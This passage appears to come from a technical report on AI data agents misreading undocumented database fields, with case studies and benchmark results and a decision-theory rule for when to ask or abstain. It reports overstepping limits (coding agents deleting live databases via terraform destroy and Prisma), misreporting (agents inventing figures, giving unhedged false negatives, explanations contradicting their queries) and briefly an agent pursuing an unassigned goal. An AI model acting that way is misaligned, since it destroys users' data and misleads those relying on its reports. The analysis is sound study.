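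The auditors wanted the agency to fill the gaps. It refused, partly because an earlier estimate had put the cost of adding presumed deaths at $5.5 million to $9.7 million, with little benefit to its own programs. The auditors conceded that adding presumed deaths would put incorrect dates in the file, though they saw little risk of marking living people as dead. The presumed dates would be another default value, which a later user might mistake for real dates unless someone labeled them.

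Experts with full access can also misread such files. In 2015, the inspector general's office counted 6.5 million people aged 112 or older with no death record. In 2023, it disclosed that the earlier data were incomplete because they inadvertently included only records with either of two entry codes, both for claims filed before March 1972. The earlier count looked plausible, and the filter was found only in a second audit.

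### Contracts that the model read only in part

In June 2025, ProPublica reported on an AI tool built to pick out contracts that could be canceled at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and benefits for former members of the military. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, had written the tool that March for the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration effort to cut spending. The first version took him two days. It used OpenAI models to find the contracts, which Lavingia labeled "munchable". The tool read documents instead of database tables, and it was a fixed script that couldn't explore as a data agent can, but the missing provenance had the same effect.

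The script had the model first extract facts such as the contract number and total value, then judge whether the contract was munchable. In both steps the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. In its analysis of the prompts, ProPublica found that the model had valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands and the correct values were in a public database. In some cases the document was an outdated version with a misleadingly large amount, and in others the model picked up an unrelated number from the page.

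The field "total contract value" had an obvious meaning, and $34 million is a believable amount for a government contract. Nothing beside the number showed which version of the contract it came from or how much of the document the model had read. But a list of the most common values would have raised suspicion, because 1,100 different contracts are very unlikely to be worth exactly the same amount.

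The model made some judgments with no information. For one contract, it marked every field "not found", then assumed the contract was for administrative or similar support and called it munchable. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of these that the VA had canceled, but this doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before termination, that VA staff corrected the wrong values, and that he "would never recommend" simply following the code's output. The VA also said that its employees reviewed each decision several times. Some VA staff said they had been given as little as a few hours to defend a contract, although that was before Lavingia arrived. Outsiders have had trouble checking this.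 ProPublica later reported that Democratic members of a Senate committee had counted 655 canceled contracts, and that the VA's own lists left out dozens and contained significant errors.

### Looking for drift in `status_cd`

The retailer's agent can begin with the kind of tally that would have exposed the $34 million contracts. This query counts the codes by the year in which each account was created:

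`SELECT EXTRACT(YEAR FROM created), status_cd, COUNT(*) FROM account GROUP BY 1, 2;`

Suppose that the old system used A for "active" and the new one uses T for "terminated". The agent doesn't know this, but it might get counts like the following, to which it has added the number of C accounts with an order in the past year:

| Year created | A | C | T | C accounts with a recent order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
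| 2017 | 610 | 240 | 150 | 10 |
| 2018 | 650 | 210 | 140 | 9 |
| 2020 | 0 | 820 | 180 | 590 |
| 2021 | 0 | 840 | 160 | 620 |

The share of accounts with a C jumps from under a quarter to more than 80%, and A, the code for active accounts, disappears from newer accounts. A recession could change how common a code is, but it is unlikely to eliminate the code for active accounts. Only about 4% of the C accounts from 2017 have a recent order, compared with 72% of those from 2020. C probably means something like "closed" in the older accounts and "current" in the newer ones.

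This is strong evidence about groups of accounts but weaker evidence about any single one. The 230 C accounts from 2020 without a recent order may belong to current customers who haven't bought anything lately. The ten C accounts from 2017 with a recent order are more worrying, because the Ts on old accounts suggest that the new system writes to old accounts too. If a customer reopened an old account in 2022, the new system would have marked it C for "current". Deleting by the filter `status_cd = 'C' AND created < 2019`, which looked right on the four sample rows, would then remove that customer. The code's meaning depends on which system last wrote it, and the creation date is only a proxy for that. A column that records when each row last changed would be better, unless the migration gave every old row the same date.

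The agent can also read the code that loaded the table. It might find a line such as

`INSERT INTO account (id, created, status_cd) SELECT id, opened, status FROM old_customer;`

which shows that the migration copied the codes without translating them. If the new application's code also sets the status to C when a customer opens an account, the agent has found the cause of the jump as well as its traces. This is usually better evidence than any pattern in the values. It isn't conclusive, since the code that engineers keep on file may differ from the code that ran, as it did on Knight's eighth server. The old application's code may also be gone, and with it the only definition of the old C.

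### What the values can't show

Each of these checks depends on a difference between old and new rows, or between two tables. If the migration had multiplied every order total by the same exchange rate, the totals would show no jump. An agent couldn't detect the change from the column alone, though it could compare the totals with bank deposits if it had access to them.

Analysis can't always recover facts that were never recorded. No analysis of the coffee shop's table will show who took milk on the first two days. The SSA's auditors could infer that a person born in 1873 had died, but not when.

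Other gaps concern decisions that people made. An agent can see that some coffees sold for $0, but it can't tell from the prices whether the company counts them as sales. In *The Value Semantics Layer*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) propose storing, for each column, which calculations make sense and what evidence supports that view. Programs would infer much of this from the data, but Mahmud and Kandogan say the meaning of terms set by policy, such as "high-risk", has to come from authoritative sources. In their example of a "sustained" negative balance, a program can work out from the data that the balance has to be followed over time, but someone has to decide how long counts as sustained.

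*Living Context Graphs* (Agrawal, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much an agent can learn about undocumented conventions by examining the data. The researchers work at Genloop, which sells software for this purpose. Their agent examined three BIRD databases and wrote a definition for every column, a technique that a later section covers. On 146 questions that depend on conventions missing from the schema, the definitions raised the number of correct answers from 19 to 20. The researchers chose the questions for that property, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary questions, but it shows that an agent can examine data thoroughly and still learn almost none of the conventions behind it.

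Even if the agent could identify every closed account with certainty, the table still wouldn't show whether the manager has the authority to have them deleted, or whether the retailer must keep them for tax purposes.

### Keeping stored definitions current

When an agent learns that C changed meaning in 2019, it makes sense to write this down so the next agent doesn't have to work it out again. Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, call such notes persistent semantic context and expect them to become more important as models improve. When they had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol classify its own failures on two benchmarks, it attributed over 60% to misreading the task or the data, such as using the wrong table or metric. In one test, the model used 12 sample questions to write itself notes on avoiding errors, and its accuracy on 42 new questions rose by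 19 percentage points, or about eight questions. A much longer set of notes about the schema lowered accuracy slightly, possibly because the model relied on it too much.

The researchers froze each set of notes before testing it, so the experiment doesn't show how well notes stay accurate as a company changes. They use the term "semantic consistency" for keeping stored knowledge about the data correct and up to date. Databases have methods for keeping copies of data consistent, but those methods depend on knowing which items are linked, and nobody has declared the links between notes written in ordinary language. If the retailer changes what C means, the note about `status_cd` and a separate note that defines "customer churn" as the monthly increase in C accounts both become out of date.

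One of the three decisions Patel and colleagues identify is who should see a change, since a definition may belong to a single user, a team or the whole company. Another is how soon they should see it. Under strong consistency, every agent has the latest approved definition before it acts, while under eventual consistency, updates spread gradually. Under query-triggered consistency, an agent rechecks a note only when about to use it. The retailer could reasonably accept gradual updates for internal slides and require the latest definition before any deletion.

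The company can repair the notes by finding and updating each affected one, or by having a model rewrite the whole set from the current data and documents. Rewriting the whole set avoids tracing hidden links, but it can recover only what the data and documents still contain. If an engineer once explained the 2019 migration in conversation and the agent saved the explanation, a rewrite could erase it.

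Patel and colleagues present these as open research questions, and other work suggests that companies are far from answering them. *Data Agents Need a Map* (2026) notes that the analysts who write semantic layers don't keep up with changes in the data, and *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (2026) describes existing documentation as partial, stale or contradictory. Mahmud and Kandogan haven't yet built the part of their system that would recheck its stored assertions when data or policies change.

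Adding dates to notes only partly solves the problem of outdated facts. *StaleBench* (2026) tests agent memories in which newer facts have replaced older ones. Sorting by date usually puts the current fact first, but it fails on the facts that change most and leaves the old version among the results the model reads. In one comparison, two memories returned the same first result for every query, but the answers based on them differed in accuracy by at least 29.5 points when the model couldn't see the dates.

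Another approach is to refresh stored information on a schedule. The system in *ChurnBench* (2026) keeps a registry of each kind of data's source, last refresh time and how long it stays valid. In a test on software licenses, the limit was one day for license assignments, seven days for prices and 30 days for contract terms. Refreshing keeps the values current, but it doesn't by itself keep their meaning up to date. A nightly copy of `status_cd` would have brought in the new Cs in 2019, but an agent with the old definition would have read them as closed accounts.

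Agents can also introduce false definitions. The system that Agrawal and colleagues built proposes new rules after it learns the correct answers to earlier questions, and it tests each rule before storing it. It answered 20 of the 146 questions correctly before it had learned any rules, 29 when it stored every proposed rule, and 53 when it used the tests. The tests require correct answers, which companies often lack. They also can't account for later changes in meaning, so the rule that C means "closed" would have passed in 2018.

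Someone also has to be responsible for the information that agents store, including tracking where it came from and whether it is still current. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study of practitioners, reports that no role in their organizations has this responsibility. Without such an owner, an engineer who changes the meaning of a code has nobody to notify. The finding is preliminary, because only three of the people interviewed discussed agent memory in depth.

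## How misread data becomes wrong behaviour without an error

A wrong or outdated definition does no damage until somebody acts on it. An agent that does so can follow its instructions, write valid SQL and still do the wrong thing, because no software along the way compares what the data means with what the user meant. In the retailer's case, the path from request to mistake has five steps:

1. The manager states a goal in words: delete the closed accounts.
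2. The agent picks a condition to stand for "closed", here `status_cd = 'C'`.
3. It previews the accounts with a `SELECT` query. The database checks that the table and column exist and that the agent has permission, then runs the query.
4. The preview looks plausible. It lists a believable number of accounts, and many of them are old and idle.
5. The agent deletes them.

The only mistake is the choice of condition. Everything after it works as designed, and the preview seems to confirm the choice because many of the accounts really are closed.

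Agents sometimes rely on a poor proxy even when the request defines what to look for. In one customer-support task in *AvalancheBench* (2026), agents had to find tickets that cite a document about the wrong problem. The instructions were to judge each citation by the content of the ticket and the document, but all four agent configurations matched reference codes and keywords instead. They missed the most common kind of wrong citation, in which the document's title matches the ticket's problem but the document is about a similar product.

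An agent can also choose the wrong stand-in when a query combines tables. A telephone company may hold a billing account number, a contract number and a network identifier for the same customer. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) points out that these are not interchangeable, and that a query joining tables on the wrong one can run normally but return the wrong records. The agent's explanation may not reveal the mistake. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the explanation says that trial accounts were left out, but the query includes them.

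### Inventions, bugs and hidden goals

Other failures can produce the same wrong number or the same wrong deletion. What sets a misreading apart is that the correct definition would have prevented it:

| Failure | What the retailer's agent does | Would the right definition of C prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Treats every C as "closed" | Yes |
| Invented fact | Reports a number of closed accounts that no query returned | No |
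| Coding error | Knows that C changed meaning in 2019, but types `>` where it needs `<` | No |
| Goal of its own | Knows which accounts are closed, but deletes others to meet a storage target nobody gave it | No |

This suggests running the agent again with the correct definition to see whether the error disappears. The test isn't perfect, because an agent may ignore what it reads, as the agents in *AvalancheBench* did. But the distinction matters in practice, because a company that monitors its agents for hidden goals will find nothing suspicious in one that is honestly trying to delete closed accounts but has misread which accounts are closed.

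An agent can both misread data and make something up in the same run. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents that fetched data through APIs, which programs use to request data from each other. In 94 of 192 runs, the last response contained no rows. In some of these runs, the agent searched for "information security" and then for near-synonyms such as "cybersecurity", but never used the data source's term. Agents retried with a different term in only 11 of the 94 runs, and no retry found anything.

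An empty response of this kind means the search term is wrong, but it is easy to misread as meaning that no such records exist. In 41% of these cases the user got a false negative, and in 28% the agent gave it without any hedge. In another 12% the agent made up a figure. Most responses did include some caution.

### Reading and writing

If an agent only reads, its mistake leaves the data intact, so anyone who doubts the answer can run a better query. A mistaken write changes what everyone else reads afterward and can destroy the evidence of the mistake. If the retailer's agent deletes every account with a C, it removes the rows whose recent orders could have shown that C had come to mean "current". An update might be even harder to notice than a deletion, because replacing each C with "closed" would leave every account in place and make the table look tidier.

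The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on the blog alexeyondata, how an agent deleted a live database in February 2026 after misunderstanding what a file described. Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent had advised him to keep the site separate from the setup that already ran a platform for online courses, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

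The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and lists the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left this file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started building duplicates. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

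While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the course platform. It then announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, because removing the resources through the program that had created them would be cleaner. Grigorev found this logical and didn't intervene. The command deleted the platform's servers, the automatic backups, and the database, which held two and a half years of coursework. Amazon found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the data, including a table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours later.

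The instruction was sound and the command worked as designed. But the agent had in effect treated "whatever the state file lists" as "the duplicates", which was reasonable until the file changed. Having a person in the loop didn't help, because when the agent announced its plan, it gave a sensible reason but didn't say which state file it would use. If it had listed what it was about to delete, Grigorev could have seen that the course database was included.

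In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Nolan (2026) attributes the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but by Grigorev's account the deletion also required swapping the state files. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run such commands, not testing his backups and leaving the database so easy to delete. With any one of several ordinary protections, he would have lost little from the same misreading.

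Another developer reported a similar accident in July. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, relays the developer's Reddit post, which is weaker evidence than Grigorev's detailed timeline. Claude Opus 5 was using Prisma, a tool for managing a database's structure, and ran a command that takes the address of a "shadow database", a scratch copy that Prisma wipes before use. The command accepts any valid address, just as `status_cd` accepts any single letter. The agent supplied the address of the live database, and Prisma reset all 22 tables.

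An undo period can limit the harm from a mistaken write. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes an agent that deleted a customer's live storage volume at Railway, a hosting company. Railway's website gave people 48 hours to reverse such a deletion, but the agent used its API, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since added the same delay to the API.

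### Right answers that rest on a guess

Misreadings are hard to count because some produce the right answer. Li and colleagues therefore score whether the agent's query returns the correct result separately from whether the agent asks about every ambiguity in the request that only the user can resolve. The benchmark's annotators mark these ambiguities. A task is a *grounded success* if the result is correct and the agent asked about every marked ambiguity. It is an *ungrounded success* if the result is correct but the agent left at least one ambiguity unresolved, and a *silent failure* if the result is wrong and the agent left at least one unresolved.

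They tested Claude Opus 4.8 on BIRD-Lite, a set of 171 tasks with an average of 3.56 marked ambiguities each. The agent could explore the database, put questions to a user simulator (a program that plays the user) and submit its query whenever it liked. It was right on 74.3% of the tasks, but had resolved every ambiguity and got the right result on only 33.9%:

| | Asked about every ambiguity | Left at least one unresolved |
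|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 33.9% (grounded success) | 40.4% (ungrounded success) |
| Wrong result | 8.7% | 17.0% (silent failure) |

More than half of the correct answers therefore relied on at least one unchecked assumption. Difficult SQL explains little of the 17%, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks the agent could solve when given all the clarifications in advance.

The table also shows that the agent was right about 70% of the time when it left something unresolved, compared with about 80% when it had asked about everything. That difference probably doesn't isolate the benefit of asking, because it's easier to ask about everything when a task has fewer ambiguities. But 70% is too high to be blind luck. The agent may often have picked the reading that most people would intend, or a different one that happened to return the same rows.

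Under Li and colleagues' definition, an agent that gives a wrong number without asking about its assumption has failed silently, even if it states the assumption next to the number. This use of "silent" is slightly unusual, because the word normally applies only when the result carries no sign that an assumption went unchecked.

### Whether a lucky guess is a fault

Li and colleagues consider silent assumptions undesirable even when the result is correct, because the same behavior could fail if the user had meant something slightly different. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

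1. The agent settled an open point without evidence of which reading the user meant.
2. Another user could send the same words about the same data and mean the other reading.
3. The agent would have no way of telling the two users apart, so it would tend to give both the same answer, which would be wrong for one of them.
4. Neither user could tell from the answer which of them had been lucky.
5. The agent could have found out at a reasonable cost.

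It follows that the agent's way of working is faulty for both users, including the one who got the right answer.

Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to care how an agent reaches them, because companies use agents for thousands of tasks and the same method will be used again. An agent that guesses at three independent points, with a 90% chance of being right on each, gets all three right only about 73% of the time. When the guesses are right, the user gets the right number sooner, and it is hard to fault the result of that single task.

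A result that is right by luck can also lead to a wrong decision later. On the four sample accounts, `active_flag` gives the right count from a partly wrong list. A manager who takes that count as proof that the agent found the right column may then let the agent use that column for the deletion.

Checking answers alone won't expose the problem. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) uses Cao and colleagues' term "corrupt success" for a correct answer that an agent reached by a defective process. In one experiment, researchers planted 50 such cases in an agent that extracts facts from datasheets. Scoring the answers caught none of them, while a program that checked which tools the agent had used caught all 50. However, the planted faults were exactly the kind the program looked for.

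The objection succeeds where a premise is false. For example, if nearly everyone who asks for "sales in March" means the most recent March, that habit is evidence of what the user wants, and asking would waste the user's time. Li and colleagues' measure would still count an answer based on that default as ungrounded if the annotators had marked the date as ambiguous. An ungrounded success is therefore a reason to look at how the agent works, but not proof that it should have asked.

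### How common misreading is

Most wrong answers from data agents probably look normal. *Fail Loudly* (2026) examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, a data-science agent that repeatedly checks its own plans, scored zero on one of three benchmarks. In 405 of them (69.8%), the agent returned an ordinary-looking result without reporting any failure. This figure covers all kinds of errors, and studies that try to separate misreadings from other errors seem to reach conflicting results.

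Ma and colleagues built the Data Agent Benchmark from interviews with companies in six industries that use PromptQL, a commercial data agent. The companies' own data was confidential, so the researchers altered 12 public datasets to reproduce the difficulties described in the interviews. The benchmark has 54 questions about these datasets, 13 taken from an earlier benchmark, CRMArena, and the rest written by the researchers. Every question requires data from at least two databases. Most also require the agent to match identifiers written in different formats or to extract values from free text, and 30 require specialist knowledge, such as how to measure a stock's volatility.

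Five models tried each question 50 times. Gemini 3 Pro did best, averaging 38%, followed by GPT-5-mini at 30%, and the weakest model scored 9%. Gemini 3 Pro's chance of getting a question right at least once in 50 attempts averaged only 69%. No model ever correctly answered a question about the patents dataset, where dates are written in many ways. These models are now old. In a later test, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 44% with the same simple agent loop, and Patel and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in mid-2026, scored more than 35 points higher on this benchmark than OpenAI's o3 from early 2025.

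Three of the researchers traced 30 failed runs by hand and drew up categories of failure. GPT-5 then sorted 1,147 runs that had ended in a wrong answer, attributing 45% to incorrect implementation, 40% to an incorrect plan and 15% to the wrong choice of data. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents generally find the right tables and columns.

This seems to contradict Patel and colleagues' finding that over 60% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from misreading the task or the data. They ran three generations of OpenAI models on the Data Agent Benchmark and on TAG-Bench, whose questions combine calculation with general knowledge and judgments about meaning. GPT-5.6 Sol then assigned each failed run to one of five causes:

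- misinterpreting the task, or relying on an invalid proxy
- using the wrong source, table, field or metric
- mismatching entities or identifiers
- getting the filtering, aggregation, ranking or output wrong
- failing to run a tool or command

The top three causes, which Patel and colleagues call semantic misinterpretation, together make up the 60%.

Much of the disagreement comes from the category definitions. The table below shows how the two schemes would classify the same errors. Ma and colleagues give the first three errors as examples of their categories, and the other placements are the most likely ones under each scheme's definitions.

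| Error | Ma and colleagues | Patel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging each book's ratings before averaging across books, when the question is about all reviews | Incorrect plan | Misinterpreted task, or wrong aggregation |
| Looking for a book's language in `description` when it is in `details` | Wrong data | Wrong field |
| Mistaking part of a book's ISBN for its year of publication | Incorrect implementation | Wrong filtering or output logic |
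| Failing to match `bid_123` with `bref_123` | Incorrect plan or implementation | Mismatched identifiers |
| Treating every C in `status_cd` as "closed" | Incorrect plan | Invalid proxy |

The retailer's agent picks the right table and column, so its error wouldn't count as a wrong choice of data under Ma and colleagues' scheme. Their 15% covers roughly one of the three causes that make up Patel and colleagues' 60%, so both findings could be true of the same runs.

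The models probably explain part of the difference too. Patel and colleagues sorted failures into the same five causes for every model generation, and found that failures to run tools and commands declined as the models improved. Misreadings can then make up a larger share of the remaining failures even as their number falls. For example, if an older model fails 70 tasks out of 100 and misreads the data in 28 of them, misreadings are 40% of its failures. If a newer model fails 35 and misreads the data in 21, they are 60%.

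Differences in the tasks are harder to judge, because both studies used the Data Agent Benchmark and only Patel and colleagues added TAG-Bench. The information supplied with the tasks may matter more. Ma and colleagues gave their agents a description of every database and hints about which identifiers match and what specialist terms mean. Agents should choose the wrong source less often under those conditions than in a company with no data dictionary.

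*DataSpace* (2026) sorted 136 failures by Grok 4.5 into different categories. It found that 71 arose when the agent put its final answer together, usually because it added or left out columns. Another 31 came from misunderstanding the task, and only three from choosing the wrong source. These counts depend heavily on which error the person or model doing the sorting treats as the cause. In 13 of the runs, the agent never submitted an answer, which looks like a failure to finish, but eight of those followed an earlier mistake such as misinterpreting the request or the data.

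Category definitions are therefore the best single explanation, and newer models add to the effect. Researchers could check this by sorting one set of failed runs under both schemes. Ideally, people would do some of the sorting, because each study relied on a language model and GPT-5.6 Sol was judging its own failures. Even then, the result wouldn't show how often agents would misread a column like `status_cd`, because Ma and colleagues scrambled identifiers and embedded values in text but never gave one code two meanings.

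## A rule for choosing between inferring, asking and abstaining

An agent that finds an ambiguous column like `status_cd` has to decide what to do before it can know whether its reading is right. It can weigh how likely each reading is against the harm a mistake would cause. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard rule for this. One part of the rule compares acting with abstaining, and the other determines whether to ask somebody first.

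### When to act on the likeliest reading

Let p be the probability that the likeliest reading is correct. Acting on it brings a gain G if it is correct and a loss L if it isn't, and abstaining brings zero. The expected value of acting, which is the average result over many such cases, is

pG − (1 − p)L

This is above zero, and therefore better than abstaining, only if

p > L / (G + L)

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the agent has to be more than 50% sure before it acts. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, the agent has to be more than 90% sure. C. K. Chow derived a threshold of this kind in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters and could reject a doubtful one instead of guessing. Researchers still call this choice the reject option.

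If abstaining causes a loss A, perhaps because the manager needs a number within the hour, the threshold falls to (L − A) / (G + L). The examples below set A to zero.

### When a question is worth its cost

The value of information is how much better the agent can expect to do if it learns something before acting. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the idea in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). For a question with possible answers y,

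VoI = Σ P(y) · V(after y) − V(now)

where V is the value of the agent's best option, acting or abstaining, given what it believes at that point. The agent should ask if VoI is greater than the cost of asking, which includes the other person's time and the delay. If every possible answer would leave the agent doing the same thing, the question is worth nothing, however curious the agent might be about the answer.

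For the retailer, assume to simplify the arithmetic that C has one meaning in every row. The agent gives "closed" a probability of 0.8 and "current" 0.2. Doing the task correctly adds 10 points whichever reading is true. Asking the table's owner, who is always right, subtracts 4. A mistake subtracts 5 on an internal slide and 500 in a deletion.

| | Slide (L = 5) | Deletion (L = 500) |
|---|---|---|
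| Probability needed to act | 0.333 | 0.980 |
| Value of inferring | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 500 = −92 |
| Value of asking | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Value of abstaining | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice | Infer | Ask |

For the slide, the owner's answer would raise the expected value from 7 to 10. That gain of 3 is less than the 4 lost by asking, so the agent should infer that C means "closed" and state the assumption beside the number. Stating it takes almost no effort and gives the manager a chance to catch a mistake. For the deletion, the best option without asking is to abstain, so the answer is worth 10 and the agent should ask.

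With these numbers, inferring beats asking only while the loss L is below 10. Making a step reversible can therefore remove the need to ask. If the agent could first copy the rows somewhere safe, and doing so cut the loss from 500 to 8, inferring would be worth 6.4 and asking would still be worth 6. The copy reduces the loss only if somebody notices the mistake while the copy still exists.

Abstaining never wins in the table, because the owner is always right and costs less than the task is worth. Now suppose the owner has left the company and the only person left to ask is right 90% of the time. If that person replies "closed", the probability of "closed" becomes

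(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.973

This probability is below the required 0.980, so the agent should abstain from the deletion even after hearing the answer it expected. After a reply of "current", the probability of that reading would be only 0.692. Neither reply could justify the deletion, so an agent that knew how reliable this person was shouldn't ask. The person would have to be right more than about 96% of the time for the question to be worth asking. A quick check of the data is a fourth option, and the agent can calculate its value in the same way.

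People seem to follow a rough version of this rule. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people short scenarios in which a friend or colleague told them to do something. A mistake might mean opening the wrong kitchen cabinet or breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they were to ask for clarification, from 0 to 100. Ratings were about 20 points higher when there was some uncertainty about the instruction than when there was none, but only about 4 points higher when a mistake would be more serious. The scenarios were imaginary, which may have weakened the effect of serious mistakes. Still, copying human habits might not make an agent cautious enough about deletions.

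### Estimating the numbers with a language model

Company databases don't list the probabilities and losses the agent needs. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to estimate the probabilities. (This is a different Dong from the one who led PRACTIQ.) The model receives a list of things the user might want and gives each a probability. For each candidate question, it predicts how the user would reply in each case, then revises its probabilities as if it had received that reply. The program calculates how much the replies to each question would improve the final choice and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero. The people running the system set the penalty and the value of success.

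They tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, on guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. In one game the model had to identify one of 100 animals, and in another it had to pick one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. With the same penalty per question, the method kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a simple confidence threshold would have stopped.

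The two games together also show how the method copes as questions become more expensive. These are the rewards with Gemini 2.5 Flash, next to the best result from any rival after the researchers had tried many settings at each cost:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
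| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best rival in 18 of 20 conditions. That is a good result for a method with no threshold to tune, since a company would rarely have the data to tune one. In the last row, however, the winning rival never asked anything. The value-of-information method could have done the same, but it ended below zero because it was penalized for questions that turned out to be worth less than it had estimated.

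Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, extended the idea to open-ended requests, where nobody supplies a list of possible meanings. Their system, REVOIR, works as follows when a user asks an ambiguous factual question:

1. A language model proposes five readings and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The program rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.
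2. The model writes five clarifying questions and simulates the user's reply to each one under each reading.
3. After each simulated reply, it revises the readings, drafts an answer and scores how well that answer would serve the user.
4. REVOIR asks the best question if its value, less the cost of reading and replying to it, is higher than the value of answering now.

The value of answering now includes the chance that the user will correct a bad answer. If corrections take little effort, it can be better to answer first and let the user object.

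The main test used CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions with a separate correct answer for each meaning. One rival, ReAct, is an ordinary agent loop in which the model decides for itself whether to ask. Another, REIGN, is a version of REVOIR that tries to become more certain, whether or not certainty would improve the answer. These results are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with the same limits on message length for REVOIR and REIGN:

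| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions and corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 5.09 | 0.568 |
| REIGN | 5.32 | 0.540 | 6.91 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR | 3.95 | 0.544 | 3.07 | 0.562 |

REVOIR's calculations gave it almost no advantage over the ordinary ReAct loop when the first answer was final. When users could correct the answer, REVOIR interrupted them 40% less often than ReAct and scored nearly as well. With two larger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave better final answers than every version of ReAct. In the ordinary loop, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low, so more reasoning doesn't necessarily lead a model to ask.

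In a second test, an agent planned cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. With profiles of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it hadn't seen. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

Both tests used programs to simulate users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the simulated user for CondAmbigQA against human judgments of whether an answer would have satisfied the user, and it matched them in 72 of 89 cases. They also made the simulated user inattentive, so that it sometimes gave replies like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when the first answer was final.

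A simulated user can recognize a wrong answer because it has the intended meaning to check against. The retailer's manager can't tell that a count of 4 should be 2, so an agent that relied on the manager to correct it would answer too readily. REVOIR's allowance for corrections therefore suits underspecified requests much better than undocumented columns.

Neither study tested an agent in a situation like the deletion. In the guessing games, a wrong guess earned nothing and lost nothing, and REVOIR's agents could get a low score but not a negative one, apart from the penalty for sending messages. L was effectively zero, which makes the threshold L / (G + L) zero too, so abstaining could never beat guessing. The results are decent evidence that a language model can judge when to ask, but not when to refuse.

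Both methods also evaluate only the next question. Suppose the retailer's agent can reach two people who are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, and that each question costs 2. One reply can't justify the deletion, so under either method the first question is worth zero and the agent wouldn't ask it. But two replies of "closed" would raise the probability that "closed" is correct to 0.997. A plan to ask the first person, and then the second only if the first says "closed", is worth about 2 after costs.

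### Wrong probabilities and missing readings

The rule is only as reliable as the agent's probability estimates, and errors in those estimates matter far more when L is large. If an agent making the slide estimates p at 0.8 when it should be 0.6, inferring is still worth 4, only 2 less than asking. For the deletion, an agent that estimates p at 0.995 would calculate that going ahead is worth 7.5 and skip the question. If p should have been 0.95, going ahead is actually worth −15.5.

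Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities matched their actual success rates reasonably well when the models guessed animals but less well when they diagnosed diseases, where success was worth more. REVOIR's probabilities are coarser. If the model scores one reading 10, another 1 and the rest 0, the top reading gets a probability of 10/11, or about 0.91. With whole-number scores, the next higher probability is 1, so REVOIR cannot distinguish 0.97 from 0.99, and the deletion depends on that difference.

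A company could compare the agent's stated probabilities with how often it turns out to be right, but this takes many cases. To be 95% confident that an agent is wrong less than 2% of the time, the company would have to see about 150 similar decisions without an error. Few companies have 150 past deletions that they know were right or wrong. For rare and destructive actions, requiring confirmation is safer, whatever probability the agent reports.

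Probabilities also mislead if the correct reading isn't on the list. In the running example, the agent divides its belief between "closed" and "current", but C means "closed" on some accounts and "current" on others. Both readings are wrong for the column as a whole, and the rule can't account for this because the two probabilities add up to 1, leaving none for any other reading.

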